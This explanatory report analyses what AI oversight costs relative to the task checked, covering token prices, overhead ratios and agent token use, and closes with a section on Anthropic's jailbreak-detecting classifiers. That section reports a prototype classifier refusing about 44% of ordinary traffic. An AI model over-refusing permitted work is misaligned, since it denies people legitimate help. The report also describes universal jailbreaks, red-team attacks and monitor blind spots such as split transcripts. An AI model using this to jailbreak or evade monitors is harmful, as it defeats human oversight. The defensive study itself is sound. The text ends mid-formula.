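# The cost of AI oversight relative to the task it checks, and why falling token prices are a weak sign of affordability

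## Token prices, task costs and the overhead ratio

AI oversight means checking an AI system's work to catch mistakes, misuse or harmful behaviour. The system that does the work is the overseen model, and whatever checks it is the overseer. The overseer may be a small classifier, another large model, a pair of models debating before a judge, or a person. Each of these costs money and often takes time.

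A company that runs a model a million times a day has to decide whether to check every run, a sample of runs, or none. The law, the company's reputation and how bad an undetected failure could be may all affect that decision. Cost nearly always does too, though it is less obvious which cost to look at. AI has been getting cheaper very quickly, but whether checking it gets easier to afford at the same rate depends on how developers charge for their models and on what a task uses up.

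### How developers price the use of a model

Developers sell language models to other businesses by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. There are three main rates. Input tokens are what the model reads: instructions, documents, the conversation so far. Output tokens are what it writes, including any reasoning it writes out before the answer. Cached tokens are input that the provider processed for a recent request and kept, so that the model need not process it from scratch. The charge for a job, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains to its customers, is the number of tokens in each category times the rate for that category, added up:

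task cost = (input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

These are the late-2026 list prices of some OpenAI models and some of Anthropic's Claude models. They come from Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI's price lists, including the September list for GPT-6 Luna.

| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
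| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every model here, and cached input costs between a fortieth and a tenth as much as fresh input. The two companies' prices are nearly identical at each level, but within either company's range the largest model costs 80 times as much per token as the smallest. This spread matters a lot for oversight because developers can use one model to do the work and another to check it.

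Price also depends on how soon the result is needed. Anthropic takes 50% off batches of requests that can wait and charges double for a fast mode on its larger models. An overseer that reviews yesterday's transcripts can get the discount, but one that must approve an action before it happens cannot, and it may need the fast mode.

### The overhead ratio

The overhead ratio is the cost of overseeing a task divided by the cost of having the overseen model do the task once without oversight. If a task costs $10 and the check costs $2.50, the ratio is 25% and the whole job costs $12.50.

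A more realistic case comes from an example on Anthropic's price page, a one-hour coding session in which Claude Opus 5.5 takes in 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The input costs $0.20, the output $0.30 and hosting the session $0.08, for a total of $0.58. Suppose a second model reads all 65,000 tokens and writes a 1,000-token verdict. If the second model is also Opus 5.5, the check costs $0.28 and the overhead ratio is 48%. If it is Haiku 5.5, the check costs $0.007 and the ratio is about 1.2%. The ratio doesn't measure whether Haiku would catch what Opus would catch. Because the ratio divides one cost by the other, a price cut that applies equally to both models doesn't change it.

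The overhead ratio counts only money. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is a broader idea that covers everything a developer gives up to make a system safer, including speed, capability, convenience and money. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave an influential early account of it in a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*. He described the tax as what developers give up by insisting on an aligned system when an unaligned one is available, and said people can work to reduce it or arrange for developers to bear it. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divides the tax into three kinds: lost model performance, the expense of developing an aligned model, and delay before its release. A company can spread the development expense over all its later sales, but it pays for per-task checks each time the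 model runs, which is a good reason to measure their cost against the task.

### How fast the price of performance is falling

The fastest recent estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a factor of 13 a year. (Claims about a longer period rest on extrapolation, as Tom's Hardware noted in *The price of AI is crashing*.)

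Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, illustrate the trend with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in science at PhD level. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, a fall that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts at roughly 725-fold. This example overstates the usual rate of decline, because a 725-fold drop over 18 months is around 80-fold a year, six times the average pace in the same research.

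Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), published seven months before Roodman's report, puts the figure at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the same range. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents a decline of about 600-fold in raw token prices, unadjusted for quality, from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class.

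*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most sceptical account of falling token prices. Zhu linked 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores and estimated that, across the whole range of models on sale, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 10% to 59%. All of that fall came from new models that were better at a similar price, while the average posted price rose slightly. In the first seven months of 2026, the quality-adjusted price did not fall at all. Zhu could not establish any decline in the cost per completed task, but this is weak evidence either way because the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026 and the data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. Zhu therefore does not offer the result as a test of Epoch's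 trend.

The 13-fold fall and the 40% fall apply to different buyers. Someone who needs a fixed level of performance and switches to the cheapest model that reaches it sees prices fall at roughly Roodman's rate, while someone who buys across the market sees a rate closer to Zhu's. Someone who always wants the best model available saves much less. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's top model in mid-2025, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, now its most capable generally available model, costs $8 and $40, after a 20% cut from the previous version that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page records. The price of the top model has therefore fallen by a little less than half in about a year and a half. Buyers may choose an overseer and the model it oversees in different ways, so the two prices may fall at different rates.

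The figures for the steepest price declines also call for caution because they rest on benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. This probably matters more for an overseer than for most other uses, since some of what an overseer reads may come from a person or model trying to avoid detection.

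### How many tokens a task takes

Two developments have increased the number of tokens people buy per task. Reasoning models write out long passages of working before they answer. Agents, which are models that use tools such as a file editor or a web browser in a loop, may take dozens of rounds to finish.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the second effect for software. They ran eight models as coding agents on 500 real bug reports, four times each. Agentic coding took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning problem about code and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, because the agent resends the entire history to the model in each round.

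Suppose that every round adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and that the whole history is re-sent to the model each time. Over 10 rounds the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 tokens. Over 100 rounds it reads 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, those 10.1 million tokens would cost about $81 as ordinary input. If every repeated passage came from the cache, they would cost about $4, including Anthropic's surcharge for storing text the first time.

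An overseer that reads the finished transcript once reads 200,000 tokens, which costs $1.60 on the same model. Excluding the cost of what either model writes, that is 2% of the agent's reading cost without caching and 40% with it. Caching lowers the agent's cost but not the cost of this check, so the check becomes 20 times as expensive relative to the task.

Usage is also hard to predict. The most expensive of the four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases Bai and colleagues saw a 30-fold difference in tokens. Spending more did not reliably improve results. Accuracy tended to peak at a middling cost, and in the expensive runs the agent more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Anyone quoting an overhead ratio for an agent therefore has to average over many runs, because the task cost in the denominator varies so much.

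Bai and colleagues compared different kinds of task, though, rather than following one task over time. The number of tokens needed for a fixed task can fall steeply. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell by only about two thirds, which implies that the newer model cost roughly three times as much per token. Someone looking only at token prices would have wrongly concluded that the task had become more expensive.

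A comparison from September 2026 also shows that token prices can be a poor guide to task costs. Willison (2026) relays a finding by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, cost about the same to run on an index of coding-agent tasks as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 2 points higher. Astra evidently used far fewer tokens, since OpenAI listed it at 2.5 times Sol's price per token.

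Models need fewer tokens for old jobs, but people keep giving them bigger ones, so it isn't quite right to say that models are becoming more wasteful. Some support comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which divided the cost of successful AI runs by what a person would have cost for the same task. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The ratio did not rise across successive frontier models, taking each model at the length of task it completes half the time, and it was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. On that evidence, the cost of a run has grown roughly in step with the size of the job.

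### Bills that rise while prices fall

A customer's bill can grow while token prices fall. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, gives the example of Uber, whose chief technology officer disclosed in April 2026 that the company had used up its annual AI budget in four months. An agentic coding tool had spread to 5,000 engineers, at $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month, or $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total. The overrun shows that the budget was too low, but it can't be used to work out a precise growth rate. Watkins attributes it to more use by more people, with no increase in token prices.

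In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Even a 13-fold annual fall in price is only about 19% a month, far too little to offset a monthly doubling in use. OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users and don't pay list price, so growth at ordinary firms is likely to be much slower.

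People can therefore use either of two signals to judge whether oversight is affordable. The absolute price signal is a fall in the dollar cost of a token or a check. The overhead ratio signal is a low cost of oversight relative to the cost of the task it checks.

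## Why cheaper tokens need not make oversight more affordable

A business pays for oversight every time it checks a task, so its oversight bill grows with the number of checks. Suppose tasks and checks both become ten times cheaper, and the business responds by running ten times as many tasks and still checking all of them. It now buys ten times as many checks at a tenth of the price, so its oversight bill stays the same.

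A fixed budget makes the trade-off clearer. If a lab has a set amount of computing power, and every task needs a check that costs a fraction r of the task, then each checked task uses 1 + r times as much compute as an unchecked one. So:

tasks run with oversight ÷ tasks run without it = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

With an overhead ratio of 25%, the lab can run 80% as many tasks as it could without oversight, and with a ratio of 1% it can run 99% as many. For a given ratio, these percentages don't depend on the price of a token. If the lab has $1 million to spend on $10 tasks, a 25% ratio reduces the number it can run from 100,000 to 80,000. If tasks fall to $1 each, the same ratio reduces the number from 1 million to 800,000.

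OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitors for training runs, tests and other internal work use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor (inference is running a model to produce output). By the formula, OpenAI can do 83% as many runs with the same compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* equates the monitoring with a fifth of a computing cluster, which is a little too high. If a cluster runs only the monitored work and its monitors, the monitors use 20 parts in 120, or a sixth.

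The dollar cost of oversight at a given ratio depends on how much AI people use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. Oversight would cost $24 a day at 1% of that and $600 a day at 25%, or $6,000 and $150,000 per researcher over a working year of 250 days. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, who used $23,000 a day, oversight at the same ratios would cost $230 and $5,750 a day.

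In mid-August, by OpenAI's earlier count, the median researcher's AI use was a little over $600 a day. A 25% overhead for oversight in October would have cost about as much as a typical researcher's entire AI use two months before. Between August and October, OpenAI halved the prices of its mid-sized and small models, but it also released a more expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, so some of the growth may come from researchers switching to it. OpenAI doesn't pay list price, so these dollar figures are best read as the value of compute it could have used for something else.

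### Which costs cancel

If each side has a single average price per token, the overhead ratio is

overhead ratio = (overseer's tokens ÷ task's tokens) × (overseer's price per token ÷ overseen model's price per token)

A price cut that applies equally to both models leaves the second fraction unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom by the same number. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, its mid-sized model, and GPT-6 Luna, its small one, at half the promotional price of their GPT-5.6 predecessors (Business Today, *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models*). Sol went from $4 to $2 per million input tokens and Luna from $0.20 to $0.10. Before and after the cut, a firm that used Luna to check Sol's work paid 5% as much per input token for Luna as for Sol.

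The ratio of oversight cost to task cost changes only if the price cut leaves out one of the two, or if something other than price changes. The table below starts with a $10 task and a $1 monitor, an AI overseer that reads what the overseen model does. It then makes both ten times cheaper and varies one thing at a time.

| What changes | Task cost | Oversight cost | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
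| Starting point | $10 | $1 | 10% |
| Both models get ten times cheaper | $1 | $0.10 | 10% |
| Both get cheaper; the task takes ten times more tokens and the monitor reads them all | $10 | $1 | 10% |
| Only the monitor gets cheaper | $10 | $0.10 | 1% |
| Only the overseen model gets cheaper | $1 | $1 | 100% |
| Both get cheaper; people also check 1% of tasks at $25 each | $1 | $0.35 | 35% (12.5% before the price cut) |
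| Both get cheaper; a fixed set-up cost of $0.10 per task, counted alone | $1 | $0.10 | 10% (1% before the price cut) |

Longer tasks leave the ratio of oversight cost to task cost unchanged only if the monitor reads everything. If the agent's reasoning grows tenfold but the monitor reads only its final actions, monitoring becomes a smaller share of the task's cost. Choosing what the monitor reads is therefore one of the few ways a developer can lower the ratio without waiting for prices to change, but the monitor may miss evidence of a problem in the parts it skips.

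When tokens get cheaper, human review costs more relative to the task it checks. If a firm has people check 1% of tasks at $25 each, review averages 25 cents a task whatever tokens cost. That is 2.5% of the cost of a $10 task, but 25% if cheaper tokens bring the task down to $1. To get back to 2.5%, the firm would have to check only 0.1% of tasks.

Set-up costs also need not fall when token prices do. For example, an overseer might need an isolated container to rerun an agent's code in. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed a 20-minute container session at $0.03 to $1.92, depending on memory. OpenAI's early November list had the same charges, although the company had halved two models' token prices in between.

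Both costs shrink again relative to the task if people use cheaper tokens to run bigger tasks. If the $1 task grows back into a $10 task, the human checks return to 2.5% of its cost and the set-up to 1%. This assumes that a reviewer can still check the longer transcript for $25, which seems optimistic.

Some of the cost of oversight can also come from running the overseen model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* examines how easily an overseer can spot problems from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The developer pays for the extra inference this requires. Because that inference uses the overseen model's own tokens, a cut in their price leaves the extra expense at the same share of the task's cost.

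### When the overseer must be as strong as the overseen model

A small model can often recognise a request for a weapon recipe, but it may not follow a hard proof or notice a back door that a much better programmer has hidden in code. If a check needs an overseer as capable as the model it oversees, the developer may have to use the same model for both jobs. The price fraction in the formula then stays at one, so only the number and type of tokens can change the ratio.

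The overseer does keep one advantage, which is that it mostly reads, and input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens. Suppose it reads once, without caching, everything the overseen model read and wrote in a single pass. If s is the share of those tokens that the overseen model wrote, the ratio before the overseer writes anything itself is

overhead ratio = 1 ÷ (1 + 4s)

When a model writes long reasoning in answer to a short question, s is close to 1 and the ratio is close to 20%. For the one-hour coding session on Anthropic's price page, s is 23% and the ratio, excluding hosting, is 52%. An overseer that reasons at length will cost more. Cutting all token prices by the same proportion doesn't change the ratio, so a full reading by an equally expensive model will still cost at least 20% as much as the task.

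How much falling prices reduce the relative cost of oversight depends largely on whether the strength an overseer needs stays fixed or rises with the overseen model. Roodman put the fall in the price of a given level of performance at 13-fold a year, and an overseer of fixed strength gets the full benefit. The price of the best available model has fallen by only about a third a year since mid-2025. Suppose the best model does a task and oversight costs 10% as much as the task. If both trends held and token counts stayed the same, that ratio would drop to a little over 1% within a year for an overseer of fixed strength, but stay at 10% for one that has to keep pace with the best model.

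A question about making nerve gas is no harder to recognise when a more capable model is answering it, so detecting misuse probably resembles the fixed case, at least until people learn to disguise their requests better. But finding errors or deception in a frontier model's best work probably requires an overseer that improves as the model does.

### Small-model and large-model prices since 2024

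Developers' price lists offer a rough test. If falling token prices steadily made oversight cheaper relative to the task, a company's small model, the natural choice for a cheap monitor, should cost a shrinking share of what its large model costs. The table shows that share for Anthropic and OpenAI, using input prices per million tokens. Output prices give the same percentages. The figures come from the companies' own price lists, with two exceptions. The GPT-5 row comes from a price tracker kept by Metronome, a billing-software company, and the GPT-5.6 row follows from the September price cut.

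| Date | Small model | Large model | Small as a share of large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| 2024 | Haiku 3, $0.25 | Opus 3, $15 | 1.7% |
| December 2024 to mid-2025 | Haiku 3.5, $0.80 | Opus 3, then Opus 4, $15 | 5.3% |
| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5, $1 | Opus 4.1, $15 | 6.7% |
| November 2025 | Haiku 4.5, $1 | Opus 4.5, $5 | 20% |
| Early October 2026 | Haiku 4.5, $1 | Opus 5.5, $4 | 25% |
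| December 2026 | Haiku 5.5, $0.10 | Opus 5.5, $4 | 2.5% |
| December 2026 | Haiku 5.5, $0.10 | Fable 5.2, $8 | 1.25% |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| 2025 | GPT-5 mini, $0.25 | GPT-5, $1.25 | 20% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.4 mini, $0.75 | GPT-5.4, $2.50 | 30% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.4 mini, $0.75 | GPT-5.5, $5 | 15% |
| Before September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.20 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $4 | 5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 | GPT-6.2 Sol, $2 | 5% |
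| December 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 | GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 | 1.25% |

At Anthropic the share rose for two and a half years, partly because the small model got more expensive, and then dropped overnight. In November 2024 Anthropic priced Haiku 3.5 at $1, four times as much as Haiku 3. Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already* (2024) quotes the company as saying it did this "to reflect its increase in intelligence". Anthropic cut the price by 20% a month later, but charged $1 again for Haiku 4.5.

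The biggest increase in Haiku's price relative to Opus's came from a price cut. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1, while Haiku stayed at $1, so Haiku went from 6.7% of Opus's price to 20%. For anyone using Haiku to monitor Opus, tasks became much cheaper, but monitoring became three times as expensive relative to the task.

Haiku 4.5 was a far better monitor than Haiku 3, so it is fair to object to comparing their prices. But a buyer who was content with Haiku 3 could keep using it, since it was still on sale at 25 cents in October 2025 (Willison, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). That buyer's share also tripled, from 1.7% to 5%, when Opus 4.5 arrived.

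Then, on October 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of the old list price, and the share against Opus fell from 25% to 2.5%. The list price somewhat overstates the saving. Anthropic estimates that the model costs about 75% less to run on average (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*), because it splits text into slightly more tokens and because prompts of more than 100,000 tokens got only a 50% cut. For a buyer with an average mix of requests, the share would have fallen from 25% to about 6%.

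Overseeing agents is likely to cost more per token than average, because agents' transcripts are long. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives a price of $0.50 per million tokens above 100,000 tokens, 12.5% of the price of Opus 5.5. A developer can avoid this higher rate by splitting a transcript. Reading 250,000 tokens in three pieces costs 2.5 cents, compared with 12.5 cents for reading them all at once, but the overseer may then miss a plan that starts in one piece and ends in another.

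OpenAI's small model went from 20% of the price of its top model in 2025 to 1.25%, a 16-fold fall. Most of the fall came from the top model's price, which rose 6.4-fold, from $1.25 to $8, while the small model's price fell 2.5-fold, from $0.25 to $0.10. The comparison overstates the fall because the table leaves out GPT-5 nano, an even smaller model that OpenAI sold in 2025.

Google's prices changed in the same direction. CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing* (October 2026) lists the price of Gemini 4 Argon as doubling from $2 to $4 on December 1, while the newest of Google's small Flash-Lite models costs $0.30. The price of using Flash-Lite as the monitor therefore falls from 15% to 7.5% of Argon's price, even though the monitor gets no cheaper.

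The ratio rose again slightly in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each cut the price of their top model from $10 to $8 and left their small one at 10 cents. Over the whole period, the ratio rose and fell with each company's pricing decisions, and it was as likely to rise as to fall when tokens got cheaper. Anthropic's ratio is now roughly where it was in 2024.

These figures limit developers less than they appear to, because developers can use one company's model to check another's. In September 2026 a firm could have checked Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Luna for 2.5% of Opus's token price, some weeks before Haiku 5.5 matched that price. But the firm would have had to send its transcripts to a second provider, which some firms can't do.

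List prices also don't measure how many tokens a task takes. According to CloudZero, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that buyers should judge the price of a completed task. That price can fall faster than token prices. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per input and output token than its predecessor. On an index run by Artificial Analysis, its cost per task fell by 36%, from $6.24 to $4.00, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

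A check that cost 10 cents throughout would have risen from 1.6% of the task's cost to 2.5%. If the developer then switched to GPT-6.2 Sol, at $1.01 a task, the same check would be nearly 10% of the task's cost. The real increase might be smaller, because the monitor has less to read when the model writes less.

### The expected-harm objection

An economist could fairly ask why the cost of the task should matter at all. On this view, a firm deciding whether to check a task should compare the price of the check with the harm it can expect the check to prevent. It should buy the check if

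c < q × d × H

where c is the cost of the check, q is the probability that the task goes harmfully wrong, d is the probability that the check catches the failure in time, and H is the loss if it doesn't. If the overseer produces false positives, their cost goes on the left with c. Judge Learned Hand proposed much the same test for negligence in American law in 1947.

If a task has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1,000 loss, and a monitor catches half of such failures, the check is worth 50 cents. The firm should buy it at 10 cents but not at $1, whether the task costs 10 cents or $10. If the objection is right, falling token prices make oversight much more affordable, and the overhead ratio doesn't matter to the decision.

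OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 gives the objection some support. The company said it widened its monitoring because of a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach what OpenAI calls the critical level of cyber capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that a model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI did not mention cheaper tokens. In the formula's terms, it had raised its estimates of q and H, and it accepted a 20% overhead and a two-week pause in some of its training.

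The rule holds for a firm that can buy as much compute as it wants and that bears the harm itself. Many firms fail at least one of these conditions.

**Scarce compute.** A firm that is short of compute has to give up other tasks to pay for its checks. Let v be what a completed task is worth to the firm and C the task cost. With a fixed budget, checking every task pays only if

c ÷ C < (q × d × H) ÷ (v − q × H)

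The left side is the overhead ratio, and the right side is the harm that a check prevents divided by the net value of an unchecked task. If the task in the example is worth $21, the right side is $0.50 ÷ $20, or 2.5%. A $1 monitor on a $10 task and a 10-cent monitor on a $1 task both have an overhead ratio of 10%, so both fail this test. With $1,000 to spend at the lower prices, the firm can run 1,000 unchecked tasks with a net value of $20,000, or 909 checked ones with a net value of about $18,600.

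This result assumes an endless supply of $21 tasks. A firm will probably do its most valuable tasks first, and once the tasks that checks displace are worth less than $6 each, the 10% monitor pays for itself. Cheaper tokens let the firm get further down its list, which brings it closer to that point. So the objection is largely right for a firm that is running out of useful things to do with its budget.

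**Competition on price.** The cost of oversight relative to the task can also matter because of the seller's margin. Suppose a task costs a firm $10 and sells for $11, for a profit of $1. Oversight that adds 1% to the cost takes a tenth of that profit, and oversight that adds 10% takes all of it. If oversight adds 25%, the firm has to charge $13.50 to make the same $1, while a rival that checks nothing still charges $11. If the harm from unchecked work falls mostly on third parties, the customer has little reason to pay the difference. After a tenfold price cut, the task costs $1 and sells for $1.10, and a 25% overhead is still 2.5 times the profit.

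The argument is weak where margins are wide, where the law makes every rival check, or where a task is worth far more than it costs. A company that pays $10 for a contract review that used to cost it $500 is unlikely to change supplier to save $2.50. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. People who value agents that highly would probably accept a 25% overhead on using them.

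OpenAI's 20% overhead is a poor test of the competition argument. A spokesperson said it reflects internal research and the company won't pass it on directly to customers, though eWeek expects the overhead to reduce OpenAI's margins.

When tasks get cheaper, people run more of them, so a constant failure rate produces more failures. A firm that runs 1,000 tasks a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious incident, can expect an incident about every 2.7 years. At 10,000 tasks a day, it can expect one every 100 days. If its regulator or insurer won't accept more incidents than before, the firm needs oversight that lets through a tenth as many failures per task. More thorough checks usually cost more, which offsets some of the saving from cheaper tokens.

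This only partly answers the objection. If every incident does the same damage, running ten times as many tasks multiplies both the cost of checking and the harm prevented by ten, so the rule for each task stays the same. The answer is stronger when harm grows faster than the number of tasks, for instance when a firm loses its licence after a third incident. Growth in tasks can even make oversight cheaper relative to the work it checks. Copies of the same model share the same flaws, so a sample of 1,000 transcripts may reveal a problem that affects millions, and the cost of that sample doesn't depend on how many tasks the firm runs.

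The economist's rule can also become a rule about the ratio, if expected harm is a fixed share of task cost. If that share were 2%, for example, the firm should buy a check that catches half of all failures whenever the overhead ratio is below 1%. The assumption may be roughly true for ordinary business errors, since a request to reformat an address usually puts less at risk than a $50 agent session with access to a company's database. It fails badly for misuse, where an answer that costs a cent to produce could help someone make a pathogen.

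### When the dollar price decides

The absolute price of oversight matters most when someone pays for it once. Suppose an auditor wants a model to read a million stored transcripts of 20,000 tokens each before a company extends a product to hospitals. Reading those 20 billion tokens would have cost $20,000 with Haiku 4.5 and costs about $2,000 with Haiku 5.5, or half that as a batch job. The auditor has no reason to compare this with the cost of the original tasks. If the product then runs 10 million tasks at $1 each, a $2,000 audit adds 0.02% to their cost.

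Oversight can also be affordable because the total bill is very small, even when the overhead ratio is high. A firm that uses Haiku 5.5 to answer a million short chats a month, each with 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, pays about $400. Having a second copy of the model read every chat costs about $200, an overhead of 50%, but few managers would worry about $200 a month. At a billion chats a month, the same ratio comes to $200,000, and they probably would.

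Research prototypes are the other clear case. A researcher with a $5,000 grant who needs 10,000 checks for a reliable result can't afford $1 a check but can easily afford 10 cents. The overseer may still cost five times as much as the task it checks, but that doesn't matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the method catches anything. Cheaper tokens can therefore lead to many more published oversight methods well before any of them is cheap enough to run on every task.

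## Anthropic's misuse classifiers, from 23.7% overhead to about 1%

Since 2025, Anthropic has greatly reduced the overhead of the classifiers it uses to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it has published enough to show how. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse these requests, but some users find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its training. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

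### The 2025 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which has two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic retrained for the job. The input classifier reads what the user sent. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Other models wrote most of the training conversations from a "constitution", here a written list of forbidden and permitted topics.

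In the prototype, both classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the prototype, and 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), acknowledged that the high refusal rate and computing costs might make the system impractical to deploy.

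For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reset the thresholds, and limited coverage to chemical weapons. This version blocked over 95% of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. With the prototype's broader list of topics, the improved method wrongly refused more traffic, about 1.74%.

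The 23.7% is an estimate based on list prices, although Sharma and colleagues call it inference overhead. The 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges they sampled averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, an exchange of that size costs 6.7 cents. Having Haiku 3.5 read all of it at 80 cents per million tokens costs 1.6 cents. The ratio is 23.8%, within a tenth of a point of the published figure.

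Reading the input accounts for about 97% of the check's cost, and Haiku reads the same input as Sonnet, so the overhead ratio is close to the ratio of the two models' input prices. At Haiku 3.5's launch price of $1, the same classifiers doing the same computation would have had an overhead of 29.7%. By the same method, a pair of Sonnet-sized classifiers like the prototype's would have had an overhead of 89%, so most of the early saving came from using a smaller overseer.

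Anthropic then let the public attack a demonstration version for a week in February 2025. It withstood the attacks for five days. By the end of the week, 339 people had spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

### Reusing what the guarded model has already computed

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. A separate classifier repeats much of this work on the same text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid this repetition by starting from activations the guarded model had already computed. They classified only prompts, because input makes up the vast majority of tokens.

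One of their methods was a probe, a very small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the function that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A probe that averages over a whole prompt can miss a short dangerous passage in a long document, so the researchers also tried scoring each token separately, keeping a running average that gave half its weight to the newest token, and using the highest value that average reached. A third kind of probe added a short question about harm to the end of the prompt and read the activations there.

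The other method was to branch off before the guarded model's last layer and retrain only that layer as a classifier. The table shows how much computation each method uses as a share of the guarded model's own, and includes separate classifiers of four sizes for comparison.

| Classifier | Cost, % of guarded model | How well it detected harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model, extra small | 0.6 | Better than the whole-prompt probe |
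| Separate model, small | 2 | |
| Separate model, medium | 9 | |
| Separate model, large | 25 | |
| Probe, average of whole prompt | 0.1* | Worse than the extra-small model |
| Probe, running average | 0.1* | Between small and medium |
| Probe, with added question | 3 | Between small and medium |
| One retrained layer | 4.25* | About level with large |

The starred figures, including 0.1% and 4.25%, are illustrative rather than measured, because the real ones depend on details of Claude's design that Anthropic keeps confidential. One layer or one probe still takes much less compute than a separate large model.

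Cunningham and colleagues also tested cascades, in which a cheap classifier looks at everything and passes on only what seems suspicious to an expensive one. The cost is

total cost = cost of stage one + f × cost of stage two

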